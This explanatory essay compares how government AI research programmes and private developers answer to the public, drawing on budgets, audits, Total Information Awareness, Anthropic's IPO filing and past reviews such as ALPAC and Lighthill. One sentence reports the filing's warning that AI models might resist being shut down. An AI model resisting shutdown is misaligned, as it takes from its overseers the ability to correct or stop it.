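# Public Scrutiny of AI Funding and Research Direction: Government Programmes and Private Developers Compared

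## What public accountability means, and who pays for AI

Public scrutiny of artificial intelligence (AI) research is how people outside a research programme find out what it spends, what it is trying to build and how it guards against harm, and how they make its leaders answer for the results. Governments have long paid for AI research, and legislators, auditors and outside scientists examine this work through established procedures: budget votes, audits, expert reviews and legislative inquiries. Journalists and citizens can file freedom-of-information requests. But most of the strongest AI systems now come from companies, which raise their own money and choose their own projects. Some of these methods apply to companies in part, and others do not apply at all.

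A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains some of the most capable AI models. Statutes define the term by the computing power used in training, and often by revenue as well. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards.

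### A definition and a test

Politicians use "accountability" as a word of praise, with little fixed meaning. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, gave it a deliberately narrow definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Critics were saying that the European Union suffered from accountability deficits, and he asked how anyone could establish that. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior. The actor must explain and justify to the forum what it has done, the forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

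Bovens splits accountability into seven elements. Four of them (an actor and a forum, an obligation, an explanation, and some conduct to explain) can be combined into whether the actor has a duty to explain itself to someone in particular. Adding the other three gives a four-part test for any arrangement: is there a duty to explain, a power to question, a power to judge, and a consequence? *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes much the same sequence as the usual one in the field, with questioning and judgement combined into one step.

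According to Bovens, the duty to explain can be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, but the actor must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A company's promise to publish its test results could therefore count, unless the company could drop the promise without having to justify that to anybody.

Whether accountability requires consequences is more contentious. Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagrees, because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". He then softens "sanction" to "consequences", partly to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Informal consequences count too, including the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. If bad publicity is a consequence,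 almost any famous organisation meets this condition, so it matters whether the actor risks a fine, a dismissal or a lost budget, or only embarrassment.

For example, a public agency might spend $50 million a year on machine-learning research, and a parliamentary committee might ask why a fifth of the money went to a project that produced nothing.

| Part of the test | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
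| Duty to explain | The agency's founding law obliges its director to report every year and to appear when the committee calls | Met |
| Power to question | Members obtain the project's internal reviews and press the director on them | Met |
| Power to judge | The committee publishes a finding that managers ignored early warnings | Met |
| Consequence | The committee cannot cut the budget, but parliament votes on it in the spring with the finding in hand | Met, through parliament |

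Now suppose that parliament has guaranteed the agency's money for ten years and that nobody can dismiss the director. The hearing would look the same on television, but the condition that it can have consequences would be unmet, except for embarrassment. If instead the project is secret and the director may decline to discuss it, the committee lacks the power to question and has to guess when it passes judgement.

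The House Science Committee (2026) prepared for a real hearing of this kind in July 2026, on the budget of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The committee's hearing charter lists the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 as $7.965 million, the same amount enacted in each of the previous two years. The sum is small, but the office has to ask for it, and the members who question it sit in a chamber that votes on the request.

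An arrangement can satisfy all four parts and still do little good. Bovens offers three standards for judging how well it works: whether it gives elected bodies control over those who act for them, whether it curbs abuse of power, and whether it helps an organisation learn from its mistakes. These standards can conflict. Tight democratic control may turn an agency into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy that learns less, and Bovens accepts that there can be too much accountability as well as too little.

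### Transparency, oversight, audit and responsibility

Transparency is the availability of information to outsiders. An agency can publish every grant it makes and still answer to nobody if no committee, court or auditor has to review the list and ask about it. Conversely, an intelligence agency may face hard questions from a committee that has real power over its budget but meets in private and tells the public nothing. Bovens treats open government as a prerequisite of accountability because a forum cannot judge without information, but making information available does not ensure that anyone examines it.

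Oversight means supervising work, often while it is still going on, and is close to what Bovens calls control. Orders, financial incentives and laws all steer conduct without requiring anyone to explain it. A minister who tells an agency to drop a line of research has exercised oversight without hearing an account. If a court rules three years later on whether the agency awarded a grant lawfully, it holds the agency to account without having supervised it. Public consultation is not accountability either, because people get a say before the decision but nobody has to justify it to them afterwards.

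An audit is an examination against a standard. It does not always bring accountability, since a company might hire an auditor to check its security, receive a damning report and ignore it. A minister who resigns after a week of questions in parliament has been held accountable without an audit. Public audit offices fall between these cases. Most have few powers to make an agency change anything, but they report to a parliament or a minister who can apply pressure. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. In vertical accountability, the forum itself holds formal power over the actor, while in horizontal accountability the actor reports more or less voluntarily to people with no such power.

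Responsibility is harder to separate from accountability because the two words overlap in meaning. Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, notes that Dutch distinguishes *verantwoordelijkheid* from *verantwoording* much as English distinguishes the two terms, although both Dutch words come from the verb for answering. Broadly, people are responsible for their duties and for what they cause. An engineer is responsible for an error even if nobody ever traces it and she is never held accountable. A minister who answers in parliament for an official's blunder is accountable for something she did not do. This is common in large organisations, where outsiders can rarely work out who contributed what and forums tend to hold the organisation or its head to account.

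### Accountable to whom

Accountability is a relationship, so asking whether a company is accountable requires specifying to whom. Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum that public bodies face: political (voters, parliaments), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors), professional (peers) and social (interest groups, clients). Each applies its own criteria, so they may reach opposite judgements of the same conduct. Shareholders are not on the list because he was classifying forums for government, but the four-part test also fits them.

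A developer might halve the time it spends on safety testing to release a model before a rival does. Its directors could report the decision to shareholders, who ask about it at the annual meeting, conclude that the earlier revenue was worth having, and re-elect the board. If the shareholders had disliked the decision, they could have voted the directors out or sold their shares. All four parts of accountability are met, so the company is fully accountable to its shareholders for the decision. It is not accountable to the public at all, because people who hold no shares have no right to an explanation or to attend the meeting, even though they bear some of the risk if the model turns out to be dangerous.

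A court or regulator may still intervene if the company breaks a specific law, so no company is wholly outside public accountability. The gap concerns decisions that are lawful but consequential. Voters can hold a public agency to account for such decisions, at least indirectly, through what Bovens describes as a chain of delegation. Power passes from voters to representatives, then to ministers, then to officials, and accountability runs back up the same chain. Public money also passes down this chain, whereas a company funded by investors explains its decisions to those investors.

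### Who pays

The official count of US federal spending on AI research comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. In NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the request for AI research in fiscal year 2026 is just over $2.8 billion. About $1.8 billion of that is "core" funding, for programmes mainly about AI. About $1 billion is "crosscut" funding, the AI share of programmes with another main purpose, such as robotics or the management of medical data. Core and crosscut funding together totalled about $3.9 billion in 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025.

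The 2026 request would therefore cut AI funding by about a third. The National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which together fund a great deal of university research, would each lose roughly two-fifths of their AI money. Congress decides the final amounts, however, and NITRD cautions that the 2026 numbers may not match final spending. It adds that actual spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed what a president requests. The 2025 estimate is safer to use in comparisons because it is based on enacted appropriations.

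Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, gives US private investment in AI as $285.9 billion in 2025. That is 68 times what the federal government expected to spend on AI research that year. Private investment had grown by 160% from about $110 billion in 2024, when it was 28 times the federal figure. OpenAI's March 2025 funding round alone raised $40 billion, more than nine times the federal estimate for that year.

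Large technology companies are also committing sums to data centres that are far larger than research budgets. Stanford HAI's list of plans from 2025 includes Google's announcement of $40 billion for data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas through 2027. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced Stargate, a joint venture that plans to put between $100 billion and $500 billion into American data centres by 2029. These plans are spread over several years and could shrink, but even the low end of Stargate's range, divided evenly over 2025 to 2029, is $20 billion a year, nearly five times the federal research figure.

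Estimates of public AI funding also differ by source. Stanford HAI searched federal award records for AI-related grants, contracts and similar agreements, and found about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, including nearly $5.9 billion in 2024, about 50% more than NITRD's figure for that year. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counts only contracts, and reports that obligated funds rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. Most of those contracts probably don't belong in a comparison of research funding, because the most common category is professional and technical services, which includes much besides research.

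| Measure | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research (NITRD) | Fiscal 2025, estimate | $4.2 billion |
| Federal AI research (NITRD) | Fiscal 2026, request | $2.8 billion |
| Federal AI grants, contracts and similar (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024, total | $20.4 billion |
| Federal funds obligated on AI contracts (Brookings) | 2026 | $7.2 billion |
| US private investment in AI companies (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | $285.9 billion |

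None of the public rows is directly comparable with the private one. The $285.9 billion counts financing events, such as venture capital rounds, for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It overstates private research because companies can also spend the money they raise on chips, electricity or salespeople, and can spend it in later years. It also omits AI work that companies like Google pay for from their own revenue. Capital spending doesn't isolate research either, since a company may use a data centre to train a new model one month and to serve paying customers the next. The federal figure is also incomplete, as the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, is on NITRD's list of participants but has no line in the budget tables.

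The ratio of 68 therefore shows only the order of magnitude. Even if nine-tenths of the private money went on things other than research, the remaining $29 billion would be almost seven times the federal estimate, and the private figure excludes what the largest companies spend out of revenue. This gap does not mean that public money has stopped mattering. *FY 2027 Proposed R&D Cuts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that private capital cannot replace public investment in science, especially in basic research. The American pattern also does not hold everywhere. Stanford HAI reports only $12.4 billion of private AI investment in China in 2025, but cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

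The public and private figures also come from different kinds of sources. Federal law requires NITRD to report to Congress every year, and anyone can read the figures for each agency. There is no comparable report for the private total. Stanford HAI takes it from Quid, whose database tracks investment deals and so shows who received money but not what they did with it. This comparison does not cover what individual companies' accounts add.

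Industry provides most of the money for AI and also produces most of the notable models. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, industry produced 87, or 91.6%. Universities produced one, industry and universities jointly produced five, and the other two came from elsewhere. OpenAI accounted for 19. The count uses a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates, so it is not a census. Different criteria would change the percentage, but only a very large change would end industry's majority. Scientists on government review panels can reject a weak or risky proposal before any public money is spent, but they had no part in approving most of these models.

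## Who controls the spending

Congress provides the money for a federal AI programme before any panel of scientists judges proposals, and it decides every year whether the programme continues. At a company, the directors commit the money, along with any investors, lenders and customers they can persuade.

### How Congress pays for a programme

If DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, wants $20 million for a new machine-learning project, its managers must ask more than a year before they can spend anything. The Pentagon adds their request to its own, the White House Office of Management and Budget approves or trims it, and the president sends the combined budget to Congress in February or, often, later. With the budget, the Pentagon publishes thousands of pages of justification describing what each unclassified research project achieved with last year's money and what it would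 do with next year's.

Congress then acts on the request twice. An authorisation establishes a programme or lets it continue, often with a ceiling on its cost. An appropriation permits spending public money on a stated purpose, and the amount can be far below the ceiling. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

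The Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from overspending an appropriation or signing contracts against money that Congress has not yet granted, and a knowing violation is a crime. When agencies commit money, they report the awards to USAspending.gov, a public database that lists the recipient, the amount and a short description. The descriptions are often too vague to show what a researcher did with the money.

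Auditors review spending after it happens. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, takes requests from its committees and has a legal right to agencies' records. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of the 23 federal agencies it examined had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five of those 20 had given complete information. GAO made 35 recommendations. It cannot order an agency to follow them, but the agency must tell Congress how it plans to respond. Each large department also has an inspector general, who investigates from inside and can subpoena documents from contractors. The president can remove most inspectors general, and in January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

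The agency's director then has to defend the programme at hearings, where the members asking about last year's failures will vote on next year's money. That is enough to pass all four parts of the test if presidents spend what Congress grants and agencies can say where it went, but neither is certain. In August 2025 GAO found that the National Institutes of Health had illegally withheld research money that Congress had appropriated. The Pentagon failed every department-wide audit of its accounts from the first, in 2018, to 2024.

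Britain's equivalent of GAO is the National Audit Office, whose reports go to the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons. The committee questions the senior civil servant who is personally answerable for each department's spending, and the government has to reply to its recommendations. British MPs almost never change the government's spending plans in advance, so most of this scrutiny concerns money already spent.

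### Total Information Awareness

Congress used nearly all of these powers on a DARPA programme called Total Information Awareness (TIA), which it shut down less than a year after the programme became widely known.

DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, and put John Poindexter in charge. Poindexter, a retired admiral, had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser. A jury had convicted him of misleading Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, and an appeals court had overturned the verdict.

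TIA rested on the idea that terrorists preparing an attack leave traces in records when they rent flats, buy tickets and move money. A team of experts would invent plausible plots and work out which records each would generate. Software would then search databases for those patterns of records. DARPA was developing the parts as separate projects, including tools to query many databases as if they were one, find links between people, translate foreign-language material and recognise faces at a distance. Officials said the tests used invented data or intelligence that agencies already held lawfully. But Poindexter had told a conference in August 2002 that transaction records were an important source to mine, and a system with access to them would have searched the purchases and travel of people under no suspicion.

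DARPA had about $10 million for the system itself in fiscal year 2003 and requested $20 million for 2004. The office's related projects cost considerably more.

*The New York Times* described the plan in November 2002. In January 2003 the Senate adopted, without opposition, an amendment by Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, and a version of it became law in February as part of that year's omnibus spending act. The law cut off research money for TIA after 90 days unless the defence secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence had sent Congress a joint report. The officials had to explain how and when they would spend the money, whether such a system was likely to produce useful predictions, and how it would affect privacy and civil liberties. Without the report, the president could avoid the cut-off only by certifying that the report was impracticable and that stopping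 the work would endanger national security. The act also barred agencies from deploying the technology without specific approval from Congress, except for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence on people who were not Americans.

Members who dislike a programme normally have to find the votes to stop it, but here the funding would stop automatically if officials did not report. The three officials delivered their report on 20 May, just before the deadline, and gave the programme a gentler name, Terrorism Information Awareness. The report met the condition, so the work continued.

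Congress ended TIA through the next year's budget. In July the Senate passed a 2004 defence bill with no money for the programme, over the White House's objections. Later that month senators drew attention to another project in Poindexter's office, a futures market where traders could have bet on events such as assassinations in the Middle East. The Pentagon cancelled the market within a day or so, and Poindexter resigned in August. The defence appropriations act that George W. Bush signed on 30 September barred spending on TIA from that act or any other. The ban also covered successor programmes and the individual components that DARPA had developed. Negotiators from both chambers directed DARPA to close the whole office except for four projects, in areas such as disease surveillance and speech translation.

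Congress ended TIA while it was still a prototype, because members objected to what it might become. No court had found the programme unlawful, and it had not run over budget. Members relied on press coverage and the one report they had forced officials to write. Formal audit played almost no part. The Pentagon's inspector general found that DARPA had never carried out a privacy assessment, but published that finding in December 2003, when the programme no longer existed.

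But the same section of the act exempted from the ban "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which Congress described in a classified annex and paid for through the intelligence budget. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

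In February 2006 Wyden asked at a public hearing whether TIA's projects had moved to the intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, said he did not know. His deputy Michael Hayden, who had just spent six years running the National Security Agency (NSA), said he would like to answer in closed session. Later that month the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two important components had moved to a research group at the NSA's headquarters. The prototype that tied the tools together had been renamed "Basketball", and Genoa II, which helped analysts and officials work through possible threats together, had been renamed "Topsail". The group later became part of IARPA, the intelligence research agency that has no line in NITRD's budget tables.

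Congress wrote the exception itself, in a public law, although people often describe this as the Pentagon evading Congress. Members who could read the annex knew what they were funding, could question the people running it and could end the funding the next year, so their committees had everything the four-part test requires. The public had almost none of this, because the sums were secret and nobody had to explain the spending to it. Since 2007 the government has published the total national intelligence budget but not how it divides the money among programmes. A ban on spending also leaves the software in existence, and another office can hire the people who wrote it.

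### What a private company can keep to itself

Nobody outside a private company can cut off its money in this way, and until recently outsiders had little information about how much the leading AI developers were spending. An American company whose shares do not trade publicly has no general duty to publish accounts. When it raises money from large investors, it usually files a short notice with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which lists the amount of the offering and the company's directors and executives but includes no accounts. British law is stricter and requires even private companies to file accounts with a public registry.

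Outsiders therefore relied on announcements, leaks and the accounts of other companies. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, annualised revenue was the only income-statement figure Anthropic had published before its share sale. Amazon, a listed company that owns part of Anthropic, had to disclose more, and told its shareholders that it had raised the value of its holding by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, recounts that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them. The accounts showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion.

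A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the SEC, normally on Form S-1. It must include independently audited annual accounts and describe its business, main contracts and risks. Once its shares trade, it must report every quarter and every year. The accounting requirements are stricter than those applied to the Pentagon, whose auditors have repeatedly declined to give an opinion on its books. The SEC does not accept a company's accounts without an auditor's opinion.

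Much of the review happens in private. A company may submit a draft confidentially, and SEC staff may then ask it to clarify accounting policies, substantiate claims or say more about risks, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. The SEC publishes this correspondence only after the registration has taken effect. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June 2026, amended it confidentially five times and published it on 26 October. The share sale, at $83 a share, raised $81.3 billion, the most in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, 24 days after the public first saw the accounts.

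OpenAI has also filed for an IPO, but confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company had ruled out a 2026 listing in September. Its president, Greg Brockman, now expects it to be ready to list in 2027, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). The same article cites documents that OpenAI sent to investors, which put its annualised revenue at around $50 billion, about $20 billion below plan. OpenAI has not published accounts that would let outsiders check those figures.

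### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its 2 November amendment give the most detailed public account so far of the cost of developing frontier AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times) reports most of the half-year figures, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the quarter that the amendment added.

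| US$ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Net loss | 12.9 | 80.7 | 23.3 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | about 9.8 |

Anthropic's net losses are mostly not cash losses. Of the $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of convertible loans, which investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. These become more valuable as Anthropic does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to the company. Operating results are a better guide to the business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it bought $5 billion of computing at short notice and at high prices, according to Rijo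 (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

The 2026 figures come from interim accounts, which companies publish unaudited. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives revenue of $4.59 billion and a net loss of $41.9 billion for 2025, the latest full year. The last number in the table is also an inference. Mint reports that computing costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion and leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter. That would be more than in the previous two quarters combined.

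The share of this that went to research is less certain. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the first-half computing bill went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, compared with $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. If that is right, Anthropic spent about 40% more on these activities in six months than the $4.2 billion the federal government expected to spend on AI research in fiscal year 2025. The comparison is rough because the estimate includes some internal use that is not research but leaves out salaries.

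The estimate is necessary because Anthropic treats its computing capacity as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between research and customers. Securities law does not require it to itemise research by project either. A company may report billions of dollars of research as one expense, whereas DARPA has to justify its $20 million project in writing.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has spent so far. Its S-1 filing in October left the total blank. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got between $782 billion and $807 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at "roughly $800b". A week later Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. National Law Review notes that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimated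 it might owe under arrangements without a fixed price. The Tom's Hardware sum appears to include most of those arrangements, so the two totals would be further apart if they covered the same commitments.

Many of these contracts bind the company for years. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave only if the supplier breaks the agreement or, in Microsoft's case, fails to deliver part of the capacity. Its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is looser, since either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A federal official who signed a contract like Amazon's without an appropriation would break the Antideficiency Act, whereas Anthropic needed no outside body's permission. The people who bought its shares in November bought into a company already bound by these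 commitments. The founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on most matters, but even without that majority, the other shareholders could not easily vote to end the contracts.

Some private backers attach conditions to their money, much as Congress does. Hindustan Times reports that Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets, and that Amazon will invest up to a further $15 billion if certain conditions are met. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, and Anthropic warns investors that such relationships could create conflicts of interest. So the outsiders with the most say over Anthropic's money have commercial reasons to want it spent, partly on their own services.

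### Ninety-three pages of risks

Risk warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. Some concern ordinary matters such as hackers and the loss of key staff. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes several that are more unusual. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, that models might resist being shut down, and that flaws could pass from one model to the next if AI systems begin building their successors. The company also warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

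Long lists of risks are normal in these documents, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. They also protect the company, because investors who have read a warning about a risk will find it harder to sue if it happens. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He finds only brief mentions of existential risk and says the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. Both readings are plausible. Few other companies warn shareholders about the end of humanity, but readers would not learn from a list of risks how likely Anthropic thinks that is or how much it will spend to prevent it.

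The law did bring out at least one fact that matters beyond the stock market. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that, by its internal estimates, its models "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety framework for AI dramatically speeding up progress, Rijo reports. Anthropic had to consider whether investors needed to know this, and anyone could read what it disclosed. But such disclosure covers dangers to the public only so far as they could affect the value of the shares, and it does not commit the company to act on them.

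The SEC does not decide whether a company's business is a good idea. Anthropic states on the covers of its original filing and its amendment, *S-1/A-1*, that no regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities" or vouched for the prospectus's accuracy. SEC staff can delay a registration that looks incomplete or misleading, but they cannot reject one because the company plans to build something reckless, as long as it discloses the plan. Investors who lose money because of a material falsehood can sue, but someone harmed by a model has no claim under these rules unless they also bought the shares.

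The four-part test can be put to each kind of organisation, with the public as the forum and spending as the conduct to explain.

| | Unclassified federal programme | Privately held developer | Listed developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to explain | To Congress, every year and project by project | None beyond a short notice of money raised | To investors, in public, on what affects the value of the shares |
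| Power to question | Committees, GAO and inspectors general can demand records | None in the ordinary course | SEC staff can question the disclosure |
| Power to judge | Congress can decide that the programme should not exist | None | The SEC can judge whether the disclosure is adequate |
| Consequence | Loss of the money | None beyond bad publicity | A blocked share sale, penalties or investors' lawsuits |

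Registration with the SEC gives a developer nearly the same duty to explain itself as a public agency has, at least for its overall finances. The overseers' powers to judge the spending differ much more. Once Anthropic has described its $895.4 billion of commitments accurately, the SEC has no further say in them, whereas Congress ended TIA even though the description it had of the programme met every requirement.

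### Public money paid to developers

Many developers also take public money, which brings some public scrutiny. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each to prototype AI tools for national security. It initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, from research money that Congress had appropriated, though the maximum is often mistaken for the payment.

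Legislators can see which budget line the money came from, refuse to renew it, and question Pentagon officials about the choice of supplier. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to explain the award to xAI, whose chatbot had posted antisemitic messages shortly before. The department's inspector general can subpoena documents about the work. Under the False Claims Act, a company that lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss.

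The form of these agreements weakens some of this oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic received "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Congress created them so that companies put off by those rules would work with the Pentagon. When payments exceed $5 million, the agreement must generally let GAO examine the company's records, but there are exemptions, and the right lapses three years after the final payment. OpenAI's agreement is also for a fixed amount. The Pentagon pays the same whatever the prototype costs to make, so its auditors have little reason to look into the company's other spending.

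These powers extend little further than the prototype. If Anthropic trains a new model with investors' money and never offers it to the Pentagon, the contract gives GAO no reason to ask what the training cost or what safety tests came before it. The threat of losing the contract is also weak, because Anthropic took in $200 million of revenue roughly every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

The government has other ways to hurt a supplier. In February 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on what the armed forces could do with its models, the Trump administration called the company a threat to national security and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. According to Hindustan Times, a judge in California ruled for the company, a judge in Washington ruled for the government in a separate, narrower case, and both rulings are under appeal. The government's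 response was far more serious than a lost prototype award, but the dispute was over the terms on which Anthropic would sell to the military. The lawsuits concerned the government's conduct, not Anthropic's research spending.

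## Who controls the direction of research

Congress ended Total Information Awareness, but Poindexter and his managers, not Congress, had chosen what the programme would try to build. Research direction is the choice of which capabilities, methods and safeguards to pursue, not how much to spend. A funder may give a laboratory $10 million a year and let its scientists decide between a chess program and a translation system. A laboratory's director can move half the staff from one method to another without changing the budget, and a committee that checks only the total would not notice.

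Governments have sometimes asked outsiders whether a whole line of AI research deserved support. Two such reviews, one American and one British, badly damaged the fields they examined. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative was far larger than the research those reviews covered, but it never faced such a review.

### Machine translation and ALPAC

By 1964 American agencies had been funding machine translation research for about a decade, mainly to read Soviet science. The main funders, the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), wanted to know whether to continue. At the NSF's request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the seven-member committee, which included linguists, a psychologist and two men who had worked on machine translation.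 The committee heard from companies and a university that were still working on it.

ALPAC treated translation largely as a question of supply and demand. It looked at how many translators the government employed, what they cost, how long they took and whether anybody read the translations. One member, the psychologist John Carroll, ran an experiment in which people rated human and machine translations of the same Russian passages on how intelligible each sentence was and how much of the original meaning it had lost. The machine translations did worse on both measures.

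In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, the committee found that there was no shortage of translators and that people had to correct machine output so heavily that the result could cost more than ordinary translation. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It still advised the government to pursue more basic research in computational linguistics, better ways of evaluating translations and practical tools to help human translators work faster.

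Zbigniew Pankowicz, who managed translation research for the US Air Force, wrote a furious reply accusing the committee of using obsolete figures, distorting the costs in favour of human translators and leaving out dissenting evidence. The agencies cut their funding sharply anyway, and most American research groups stopped work on machine translation for years. The agencies paid much less attention to the committee's advice to fund the underlying science.

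### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of AI proposals, and researchers in the country's leading AI department, at Edinburgh, were quarrelling with one another. In 1972 the council asked Sir James Lighthill for a personal review of the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician, famous for his work on fluid dynamics, who had never worked in AI. He read the literature and consulted researchers, but had no committee and ran no experiments.

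Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as software to read printed characters or guide missiles. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain. Category B was the building of robots, which he thought was supposed to connect the other two. He found some successes in A and C and almost none in B, and concluded that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers once promised.

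Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step of a problem, there are ten billion possible sequences after ten steps. Researchers could keep the number down by giving the program detailed knowledge of a small subject, but he doubted that this would ever work for real-world problems. He expected category B to disappear within 25 years.

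Lighthill finished his report in July 1972, and the council published it the next year in one volume with comments by four other scientists. One of them, Donald Michie, was the Edinburgh researcher whose robotics work was most at risk, and he defended that work. Another, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, argued that AI's real value lay in explaining human thought, a subject he called "cognitive science". In May 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the American AI pioneer John McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London, in an event filmed by the BBC. McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left no place for AI as he understood it, which was the study of how to solve problems, regardless of who or what solves them.

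The government then ended support for AI at most British universities. Large-scale public funding returned only in 1983, with the Alvey programme, after Japan announced an ambitious computing project.

### Strategic Computing

The same Japanese project alarmed the US government. In October 1983 DARPA published a plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, which would develop chips, computer designs and AI software together and demonstrate them in military machines, including a self-driving vehicle. DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions by 1985, and about $1 billion in total by the time the programme ended in 1993. In their 2002 history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe its goal as a machine that would see, hear, speak and think like a human.

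DARPA did not ask an independent committee whether its ten-year research plan was sensible. In 1984 members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded by American computer scientists, published an unsolicited assessment arguing that nobody could test battlefield software well enough to trust it in a real war. They could criticise the plan because DARPA had published it, but they had no power over it.

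The programme changed because of an internal assessment. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI research severely. He thought DARPA should "surf" on the most promising technology rather than "dog paddle", and that AI was not the next wave. People within the programme also blamed poor organisation and the difficulty of making separately built parts work together.

Roland and Shiman concluded that the programme never came near its main goal, though it met some narrower ones. Its self-driving vehicle laid groundwork for later driverless cars. A logistics planner called DART helped the armed forces during the Gulf War, and its admirers claim it saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous 30 years. That claim may be generous, but DART was one of the programme's most useful products, and it appeared only a few years after Schwartz had cut AI funding.

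### How wrong the reviews were

ALPAC's critics have a good case that it was narrow. The committee considered the translation needs of American agencies, mostly from Russian, and gave little thought to countries that had to publish in several languages. By 1977 a Canadian system was translating weather forecasts between English and French every day. Weather forecasts have a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases, so this did not refute ALPAC's doubts about translating scientific papers. The committee's view of the near future held up well, and the systems that now translate almost anything use methods and computing power that did not exist in 1966.

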